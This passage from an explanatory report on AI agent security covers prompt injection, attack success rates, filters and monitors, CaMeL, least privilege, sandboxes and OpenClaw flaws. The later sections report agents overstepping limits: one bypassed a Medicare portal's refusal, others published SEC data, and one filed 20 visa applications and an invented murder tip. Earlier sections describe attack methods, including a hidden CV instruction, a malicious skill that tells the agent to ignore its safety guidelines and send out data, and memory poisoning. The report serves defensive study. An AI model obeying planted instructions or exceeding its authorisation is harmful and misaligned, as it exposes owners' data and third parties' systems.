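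Willison lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen the problem between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. There is much less evidence of large real losses. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison records telling The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Injection was among the most common weaknesses, but that category includes older kinds of code injection, and the researchers treat the posts as reports rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

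An injection cannot steal data if any part of Willison's condition is missing. Suppose Maria's assistant cannot send anything, and the program that displays its summaries loads no images and shows no links. The assistant still reads her private mail and the stranger's message. The injection may put her bank details in the summary, but only Maria will see them. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. The company's security chief said the setting reduced functionality and was meant for people at higher risk.

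Sabotage has fewer requirements than data theft. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it. If this works, the applicant gets an interview without receiving any data. Similarly, an email could make Maria's assistant leave a colleague's warning out of the summary, and she would have no reason to look for it. An agent that can delete files could destroy them without any outside connection. Willison's condition is therefore a test for theft, and an agent that passes it may still give false answers or damage data. OpenAI warns that an injection can affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode.

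### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

In July 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on its tests of the model. One test uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. Competition participants looked for injections that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money, in 28 scenarios. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt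 rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because successful attacks cluster, as agents' ordinary errors do, with some scenarios allowing quick success and others none at all. The gap between predicted and measured rates widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

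The most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rates for two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. Any such safeguards would make Anthropic's lead more impressive, but Anthropic chose which attacks to include.

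In a second test, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the results for models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with input filter | Scenarios breached, with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
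| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by more than 90%, but the number of scenarios breached at least once fell by less than half. The number of scenarios breached matters more if an attacker needs only one success. Anthropic argues that the test favours attackers, since real ones don't know the target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. But the test also puts attackers at a disadvantage, because Shade had trained against earlier models, while a determined attacker could practise on Opus 5 itself.

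The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the type of agent. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Browser agents have since improved greatly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

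Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that preventing these attacks is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular ones. Willison's answer to such optimism is that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Which view fits a given agent depends largely on how many chances attackers get. An attack success rate of 0.2% is reassuring if one stranger sends one email, but an attacker who writes one hostile web page that 10,000 agents read can expect about 20 successes.

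### Training the model to resist

Developers train models on examples of hostile text in tool results and reward them for completing the user's task anyway. They can also wrap outside text in tags that mark it as data. David C reports that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder.

The improvement can be large. The success rate of Shade's attacks fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. Neither model had added safeguards, so the drop reflects a change in the models themselves. Training adds little to the cost of running an agent, but a model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents may ignore some that its owner wanted it to follow. Attack success rates don't measure this problem, since a model that ignored every document would have a rate of zero.

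Training can make a model tend to resist these attacks, but a new attack may still succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including some based on training and some on filters. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers tailored new attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns against relying on fixed sets of attacks.

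### Filtering what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks text before the agent uses it or actions before the harness carries them out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system with both kinds. In auto mode, an input filter scans web pages, files and tool results, and adds a warning to the context if something looks like an injection. A second model compares each tool call with what the user asked for, and blocks calls that seem destructive or would send data to the wrong place. If it blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

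Input filters alone cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in the Shade test by about two-thirds. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards require extra computation and sometimes interrupt legitimate work. At one company using auto mode, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action, counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

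Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let through 5.83% with a comparable filter in OpenAI's own harness, and 19.03% with full access and no filter. But the Claude models let through only 0.09% on average without safeguards, so the result mainly reflects the models themselves and shows little about how much auto mode adds. This was also another test of reused attacks, which the firm had developed against an older Claude model.

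Willison welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed out that a hostile instruction can look like a normal part of the job, such as installing a software package, and doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent that. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Claude Code in auto mode ran malicious code in most of his trials. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger ran each version of the attack only five times, with three or four successes. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Willison (2026) later accepted that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the attack misled the agent about its working environment rather than getting it to follow a hostile instruction. The result still matters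 to anyone who relies on the filter, because the malicious code ran.

Filters that search for known phrases are weaker still, because attackers can reword their requests. In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rank written safety rules lowest among protections for OpenClaw, partly because an attacker can tell the agent to remove them. They rank a separate monitor highest because it runs outside the agent. The ranking is their own judgement and favours a monitor they built. That monitor is also an agent, so it may be confused in some of the same ways.

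### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Designers can also assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and build the software so that the text cannot determine what happens next. David C cites CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major designs of this kind. CaMeL splits the work between two models. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail and send the summary to her colleague Priya.

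1. The first model sees only Maria's request. It writes a short program to fetch the mail, get a summary and send the result to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the mail.
3. The second model reads the mail and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before sending the summary, it checks that a written policy allows this data to go to Priya.

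The stranger can still get a cake recipe into the summary, but cannot add a recipient or another step, because the first model wrote the program before any part of the system opened the mail. The labels the software attaches to data are a version of Hardy's capabilities, and CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning".

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the policies. The design suits tasks that the first model can plan in advance, and works less well for a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the next step depends on the email. Its guarantees cover where data goes and which actions the software takes, but not whether the summary is true, so a stranger could still cause Priya to receive a misleading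 one.

Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a simpler rule for designers. Under it, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The third property is broader than Willison's, which is only a way to send data out, so the rule also covers some sabotage. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and Maria's private files would not be allowed to delete those files without supervision.

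The rule is a design principle, so it has no attack success rate to measure, and its benefit depends on how strictly designers apply it. Its main drawback is that many of the most useful assistants need all three properties. The rule also allows an agent with no private data to read untrusted text and edit a public website, and an injection could make that agent deface the site.

When a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule calls for supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions, but approval can be a weak safeguard. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers used a coding agent and, partway through, saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects,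 so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic's real users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex. Users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, which suggests they check plans more carefully, so a supervisor may do more good by reviewing one plan than by approving each step.

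## What broad access to a device adds to the danger, and how access can be limited

An agent that makes a mistake, or follows a stranger's instructions, can do only as much harm as its accounts and permissions allow. An organisation can estimate its expected yearly loss from four quantities: the number of actions the agent takes in a year (n), the share that go wrong (p), the chance of catching a wrong action before it becomes irreversible (c), and the average harm from a wrong action that isn't caught in time (H).

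expected loss = n × p × (1 − c) × H

A better model lowers p. The agent's authority largely determines H, and it also affects c, because powerful commands tend to take effect immediately and on many machines.

### One error rate, two sets of credentials

Suppose an engineering office has an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a year, and one call in 1,000 is a mistake that matters. That makes ten bad calls a year. (All the numbers in this example are fictional.)

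The office might give the agent a read-only credential for one project. A bad call then means the agent reads an outdated file and puts a wrong figure in a report. Colleagues catch half of these errors in time, and each of the rest costs $200 to correct. With 10 bad calls a year, the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × $200, or $1,000 a year.

Suppose the office gives the same agent administrator credentials. Nine of the ten bad calls still put wrong figures in reports, but the tenth would wipe a shared drive. Losing the drive would cost $500,000, and the office has only a 20% chance of stopping that call. The expected loss is 9 × 0.5 × $200 plus 0.8 × $500,000, or $400,900 a year.

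The loss is about 400 times higher with the same error rate. To bring the loss back to $1,000 by improving the model alone, the office would need an agent that made one bad call in about 400,000. Testers would have to run about 1.2 million calls without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

A trial year without a serious loss would give the office only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because even with administrator credentials, about 45% of years would pass without one.

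The difference is even larger when the agent is controlled by an attacker, who can target the shared drive every time, whereas accidents hit it only one time in ten. Ten hijacked calls with administrator credentials would cost an expected $4 million. With the read-only credential, the attacker could spoil some reports but could steal the project's files only if the agent had a way to send them out.

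### What an agent inherits from its owner

An office worker's account usually gives access to far more than the worker uses in a week, such as years of old email and files from finished projects. This causes little trouble while the only user is a busy person, but an agent running under the same account can search all of it in minutes.

Sims writes in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that the program needs unrestricted access to files, apps and logins to do everything it offers, and that some users have given it their credit card details. Researchers at Token, a security company, found that a fifth of its clients were using OpenClaw, possibly without approval from their IT departments. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, such assistants blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat.

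User reports suggest that excessive access is a common problem. Akhond and colleagues classified the OpenClaw problems in their collection of Reddit posts and GitHub issues by standard type of software weakness, and found 521 instances of 59 types. Access problems, such as missing authentication or permissions broader than the task required, accounted for 35%, exposed data for 18% and injection for 17%. In one post, a user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. These percentages are based on what people noticed and reported, so they are a poor guide to which problems do the most damage.

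An agent also needs passwords and keys for the services it uses, and it can expose them during ordinary work. Akhond and colleagues used dummy passwords to reconstruct one way this can happen, based on a user's report. When the user asks the agent to find a fault in a project, the agent opens configuration files that contain passwords, and the harness adds their text to the context. The passwords can then appear in the agent's reply or in a log. A stolen key can do more lasting harm than a leaked document, because the thief can keep using it from another computer after the owner has shut the agent down.

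Lasting memory lets a single successful attack affect later work. Pirch and colleagues wrote a skill with a script that overwrote the agent's memory file, and it worked on all three agents to which the attack applied. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted instructions survived a restart and influenced the next conversation. Some of its attacks instead changed the agent's settings so that later sessions started with weaker safety controls. Attacks on OpenClaw's memory and settings succeeded 77% of the time with GPT-5.4 as the model and 10% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

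### Skills that nobody has checked

Installing a skill gives its author influence over a program that already has the owner's access. Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw and checked its files with a scanner their team had built. The scanner produced nine findings, two critical and five high-severity. The skill contained an instruction to run a command that silently sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. It also contained a prompt injection meant to make the agent ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking.

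Somebody had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the repository. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested only this one skill, and its researchers give no count of people who lost data. But the attack needed no bug in OpenClaw, which loaded and followed the skill as designed.

Some estimates of dangerous skills count malicious ones, while others count skills with security flaws, which can be honest mistakes and may never harm anyone. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. The audit reported in eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* counted flaws, as did a broader analysis, cited by Chang and colleagues, that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 agent skills. eSecurity Planet also quotes a warning that scanning a skill once, at installation, is not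 enough, because its code can change at any time.

Some skills come with a plugin, which is ordinary program code that OpenClaw loads into the gateway. The code runs there directly, so the model cannot refuse to run it. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, malicious plugins succeeded every time with all five models, both on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's more protected version of it. They never succeeded on SeClaw, a security-focused variant, because it does not load plugins that come with skills.

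The choice of model matters more when a skill includes a helper script that the model has to run, but the model that resists most attacks may not be the safest in this case. On NemoClaw, 16 of 20 malicious scripts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and eight against GPT-5.4. Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to Opus following the user's request for the script more faithfully.

### Exposed control panels and connected machines

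OpenClaw's owner can manage it through a web page, and anyone else who reaches that page may be able to do the same. The Russian magazine Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) describes how Jamieson O'Reilly, of the security company Dvuln, checked several dozen installations he could reach over the internet and found eight completely open. OpenClaw automatically trusted connections that seemed to come from its own computer. Many owners route outside traffic to OpenClaw through another program, called a reverse proxy, and if they set it up wrongly, all of that traffic seemed local. Through an open management page, a stranger could read chat histories, copy keys and run commands. One page displayed the code for linking a new device to the owner's account on Signal, a private messaging service.

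Restricting the gateway to its own computer does not fully solve this, because the owner's web browser runs on that computer too. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* covers a weakness found by researchers at the security firm Oasis, which worked as follows:

1. The owner visits a hostile website.
2. A script on the page opens a connection from the browser to the gateway.
3. The script tries one password after another until it finds the right one.
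4. The gateway accepts the script as a trusted device, and the attacker gains full control of the agent.

The attack needed no skill or plugin. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of learning about it, and TechRadar mentions no victims.

The attacker could also list the other devices connected to the gateway, which OpenClaw calls nodes. These include the owner's phone apps and other computers. The gateway can send commands to any of them, so one weak password may put several machines at risk. Stolen keys can also expose other machines. A Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues described a skill that quietly took cloud credentials and SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to remote servers. On an employer's network, the damage from one laptop therefore depends partly on which servers its owner can log in to.

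### What happened when researchers attacked whole systems

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, each installed in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could reset after every run. Besides OpenClaw and NemoClaw, they tested IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite, and Nanobot, which has a small codebase. They used the recommended settings wherever possible. They counted an attack as successful if monitoring software detected its intended effect on the system within three tries. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

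| Agent | Tool interface (2 attacks) | Isolation of users and skills (5) | Sandbox (5) | Outside communication (2) | Logs (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| IronClaw | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so their totals look slightly better than they should. All four agents gave one user's secret to another user and messaged a third party at an attacker's request.

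In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone with permission to message the agent, so the results are more worrying for an office that shares an agent than for an owner who lets nobody else contact it. The main comparison also used Qwen3.5, an open model that rarely refused. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, without adapting their prompts to the new model, only five attacks succeeded. Those five included downloading and running a program, and deleting the log. On IronClaw, switching to GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had succeeded.

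Niu and colleagues compared more models. They ran 406 attack tasks on the real agent software, with simulated Google services and fake passwords planted among the files. In the credential-theft tasks, a program searched nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages and logs, for the fake passwords. Other tasks tested memory and whether hostile documents could change the agent's decisions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

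| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

GPT-5.4 on the hardened SeClaw had the same overall rate as Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary OpenClaw. Running Opus on SeClaw hardly lowered the rate further, but the average security score, which accounts for how serious each password leak was, rose from 0.69 to 0.85 out of 1.

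Hardening even made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to some attacks. On OpenClaw, the model wrote notifications as free text and often left passwords out. On SeClaw, the model had to fill in a form with required fields, and it entered the real passwords.

The researchers chose the tasks to test for protections they believed were missing, so the 70% success rate does not mean that 70% of attackers would succeed against ordinary users. Models released since then resist injection better, but improving the models would do nothing to stop the plugin attacks.

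### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

Both experiments used versions of OpenClaw from March and April 2026. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, addresses some of the problems. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the installer now stops if a network installation would let anyone in without a login. According to TechSpot, the new version keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and the model's context, shows where a plugin comes from before installation, and can restrict file access to the workspace.

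However, the sandbox remains off by default. Reviewers also criticised the release for leaving stored passwords and keys unencrypted on disk. The installer searches the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys and offers to use them. This saves time but encourages owners to connect an existing account instead of creating a separate one for the agent.

Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session, with permissions ranging from reading to full participation. According to Help Net Security, OpenClaw's developers say these controls are not a security boundary, but an office could easily mistake a colleague's "read-only" setting for one. An incognito mode keeps conversations out of the usual saved record, but every message still goes to the model's provider, and the agent can still change files.

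### Narrower accounts and credentials

Least privilege directly reduces H in the formula. If an agent's job is to summarise one mailbox, its credential should allow it to read that mailbox and nothing else. Least privilege was also the most common kind of advice (27%) among the 543 suggestions that Akhond and colleagues collected from Reddit.

Limiting an agent to the access its task needs cannot prevent it from misusing that access. An agent that needs permission to delete old records may use it to delete the wrong ones. Someone also has to work out in advance what each task requires, and the available permissions may be too coarse to match it. IronClaw offers only four kinds of permission for tools in its sandbox. If a service combines reading and sending mail in a single permission, the owner cannot grant one without the other.

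An organisation can give the agent a separate identity, with its own account instead of the employee's. It can then give that account fewer rights, see which actions the agent took, and shut the account off without locking out the employee. One Reddit user suggested giving the agent its own GitHub credential that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If the project requires another person to accept each proposal, the agent can prepare most of a change but can't put it into use.

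But a separate account can still be too powerful. Administrators often give a new account broad rights so that the agent doesn't fail halfway through a job, and then never reduce them. Some tasks also require the agent to act in the owner's name, such as replying to the owner's mail. If the agent runs on the owner's everyday computer, it may also find the owner's saved logins and use those instead.

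Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful, for example to 15 minutes instead of a year. They are a good defence when someone finds a key in an old log, but they do little against a program that copies a thousand files in its first minute, or against an attacker who still controls the agent when it requests the next key.

### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox puts files and programs out of the agent's reach, whatever text the model produces. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues aimed at sandboxes, such as stealing credentials from the owner's home folder and rewriting the agent's own code. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four, but an attacker could still change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

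Yet Niu and colleagues found that NemoClaw's average attack success rate was only 1.8 percentage points below OpenClaw's. The two results are compatible because a sandbox protects what is outside it, whereas most of their attacks targeted passwords, memory and documents that the agent could reach inside. A sandboxed agent with a working email password can still send email. A dedicated computer, which Sims recommends over using the owner's main machine, has the same limitation. It protects the files on the main machine, but not an online account the owner has connected to the dedicated one.

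A network allowlist blocks an agent from contacting any address that isn't on the list. This makes it harder to send stolen files to an unknown server, as long as every tool has to obey the list. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw was the only agent that refused to fetch an arbitrary web address. IronClaw had an allowlist for some tools, but the attack still worked.

An allowlist also does not check what the agent sends to an approved address. NemoClaw could still message a third party through Telegram, which was permitted because the agent used it to talk to its owner. If an agent uses a cloud mail service, the allowlist has to permit the mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone. Blocking unwanted messages requires a further check on recipients and content.

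### Logs, reversible actions and approval

Logs help investigators find out what happened, and an alarm based on them may stop an attack that is still under way, but logs by themselves do not prevent the initial harm. They are also unreliable if the agent can edit them. Three of the four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues let an attacker remove a secret from the session log. The researchers recommend storing logs where only the harness can write, and where it can add entries but not change them.

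Detailed logs create their own risk because they may contain passwords. In some of the attacks by Niu and colleagues, a harmless request led an agent to read its own log and repeat the credentials it found there. Incident investigators need to read these logs, but the agent usually does not.

Making actions reversible raises c. Moving files to a trash folder or saving emails as drafts gives people time to notice a mistake. Backups help if the agent's credentials cannot delete them too, but they cannot undo the disclosure of a secret or recover a payment the recipient has already spent. Someone also has to notice an error before they can reverse it. SeClaw audits the agent's memory and can restore an earlier copy, yet Niu and colleagues found that these features reduced the success rate of attacks on memory by only about one percentage point.

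Human approval can catch an error before it takes effect, but only if the person reads the request. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, the tendency to click through repeated prompts, and compare it to how people grant permissions to phone apps. They do not measure it, but in the Anthropic study described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

If staff at the fictional engineering office did no better, asking them to approve each command would reduce the expected loss from a wiped shared drive from $400,000 to about $346,000. A filter that blocked 89% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did in the same study, would reduce it to $44,000. These rates come from one kind of planted command and may not apply elsewhere. Even with that filter, the expected loss would be 44 times what it is with the read-only credential, so the filter would be a poor substitute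 for removing access the agent does not need.

People may check approval prompts more carefully if there are fewer of them. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking all 10,000 of the office's tool calls would take 83 hours a year, while checking only the 200 irreversible ones would take less than two. People also need to see what they are approving. Akhond and colleagues cite an OpenClaw issue in which users had trouble checking actions before they ran. The developers fixed it by adding a screen that lists pending actions. In version 2.0, a one-time approval of an automated task expires if the task's behaviour changes, so a harmless routine does not stay approved after someone rewrites it. This does not help if the owner approves the new version without reading it.

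### How much ordinary computer security can fix

Pirch and colleagues argue that agents have many of the problems operating systems had decades ago, and that developers can reuse the solutions. An operating system keeps users' programs apart and checks each request for a file, so its security does not depend on users behaving well. A harness could likewise enforce limits on the model, even when the model produces a harmful tool call. The researchers claim that combining the protections now scattered across different agents would improve security without new research.

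Their own results give this claim considerable support. Of the 16 attacks, 10 failed against at least one of the four agents, so a single agent that combined their best protections might stop most of them. No agent blocked the other six, which included running a downloaded program and obtaining another user's secrets. Those six may still be preventable, since operating systems have long kept users' data separate, and Pirch and colleagues think a harness could give each tool only the part of the context it needs.

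The opposing view is that people want these agents because of their access. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such systems more interesting and more dangerous, and called this their "fundamental tension". To check an email against a calendar and reply, an assistant must combine information that strict isolation would keep separate. Phone apps are easier to restrict because their makers know in advance what each app does, while the owner of a general assistant may ask it for anything.

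SeClaw's results support this objection too. Its biggest advantage over OpenClaw was against malicious skills, and Niu and colleagues attribute much of that to features SeClaw lacks. SeClaw does not load plugins that come with skills, and six of the ten attacks on settings could not work because it doesn't have the settings they would change. Owners who rely on those features would have to give them up for the extra security.

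Both arguments are right about different kinds of access. Ordinary security measures can remove the access a task does not use, which is a lot when an agent runs with its owner's whole account, but they cannot make the remaining access harmless. With the unused access removed, an agent that checks figures in one project poses very little danger. An agent told to handle whatever arrives in an inbox remains dangerous even in a well-built sandbox, because it needs to read messages from strangers, use private information and send replies.

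The loss of usefulness may be modest for tasks that people can define in advance. CaMeL, the design that plans an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, came within seven percentage points of an unprotected agent on office-style tasks. An organisation with predictable work could therefore replace one general assistant with several narrow agents, each with its own account. It would also have to control what the agents share, because separate accounts offer little protection if every agent can read the same folder. Niu and colleagues included attacks in which a password leaked from one agent to another through a common workspace.

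## Agents that exceed what they were authorised to do

An agent takes an unauthorised action when it exceeds its authorisation and no attacker induced it to do so. Suppose an owner asks an agent to delete old drafts, and the agent finds the drafts folder locked and resets the owner's password to get in. The owner never agreed to a password reset. No outsider steered the agent, and the reset was not an error, because the agent carried it out correctly.

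In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing exceeded their authorisation on government websites in Australia and the United States. The information exposed was minor in every known government case. The cases matter because they happened while the agents were doing routine work, such as looking up statistics and filling in forms.

### Hard cases for the definition

Vague instructions are the most common difficulty. If a user writes "sort out my trip to Berlin" and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, reasonable people could disagree about whether the user authorised the purchase. One test is whether the user would have agreed if asked first. Applying it means guessing what the user would have said, so for anything irreversible it is safer to treat silence as a refusal.

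An action can be unauthorised even when it results from a software error. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval was still in force when her agent deleted her email. She believes the harness had dropped the instruction from the context, but the deletions were unauthorised either way. If she is right, training the model to obey more faithfully would not have helped, because the instruction was no longer in the context.

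The hardest case is an agent told to attack a network that is described as simulated but is really someone's live system. The tester has authorised the attack, but the owner has not. Authorisation has to come from the system's owner as well as from the person who sets the task, so the attack is unauthorised whatever the agent was told. The tester's share of the blame depends on how clear the signs were that the target was real.

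### The Medicare portal

BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

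An internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal denied its request, the agent bypassed the restriction and retrieved both public and non-public files.

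OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics. The harm was therefore small, but the model had written to a government server as well as reading from it.

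OpenAI said publicly that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This account rules out a deliberate attack by the company, but does not explain why a refused request led to a break-in.

### The US government sites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering information from US federal websites over the summer had done things nobody had asked for. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, agents found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys, which are codes that let a program request government data, but collected only public information.

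The SEC said that no non-public information was accessed, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) also reports a more serious claim by Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried unsuccessfully to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

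The SEC case would be easy to miss in a security review because the agents were free to read the information and no password or secret was involved. Their task was to collect material, but they published it. On a network that holds controlled unclassified information, the same mistake could be a serious breach.

### The visa applications and the murder tip

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. The practice version did not work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there.

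The State Department separately confirmed that it had received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic test model. They were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and nobody hacked its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice form. The failed form probably explains at least some of the applications, but Anthropic's post does not say so outright.

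Sources disagree about when the agent submitted the 20 visa applications. Both PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which credits Anthropic and the Washington Post, date one application to May 2026. PJ Media dates the other 19 to August 2025, and HuffPost Greece dates them to August 2026. If the later date is right, the agent submitted those 19 after Anthropic had publicly reported other incidents and begun searching its records for more.

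Anthropic called the real-world effect minimal. According to TecnoAndroid, the company explained that agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous. But a White House task force described the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and no public evidence shows that the model was trying to obtain a visa.

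In a related incident during a test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website collecting tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented claim that someone matching a description had been near the scene. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached homicide investigators, who would otherwise have had a false lead whatever the model's reasons.

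These form submissions differ from the Medicare case because anyone with a web browser can send a visa application or a police tip. The agents were able to submit the forms but did not have permission to do so. Security software that looks for break-ins would not have flagged the submissions.

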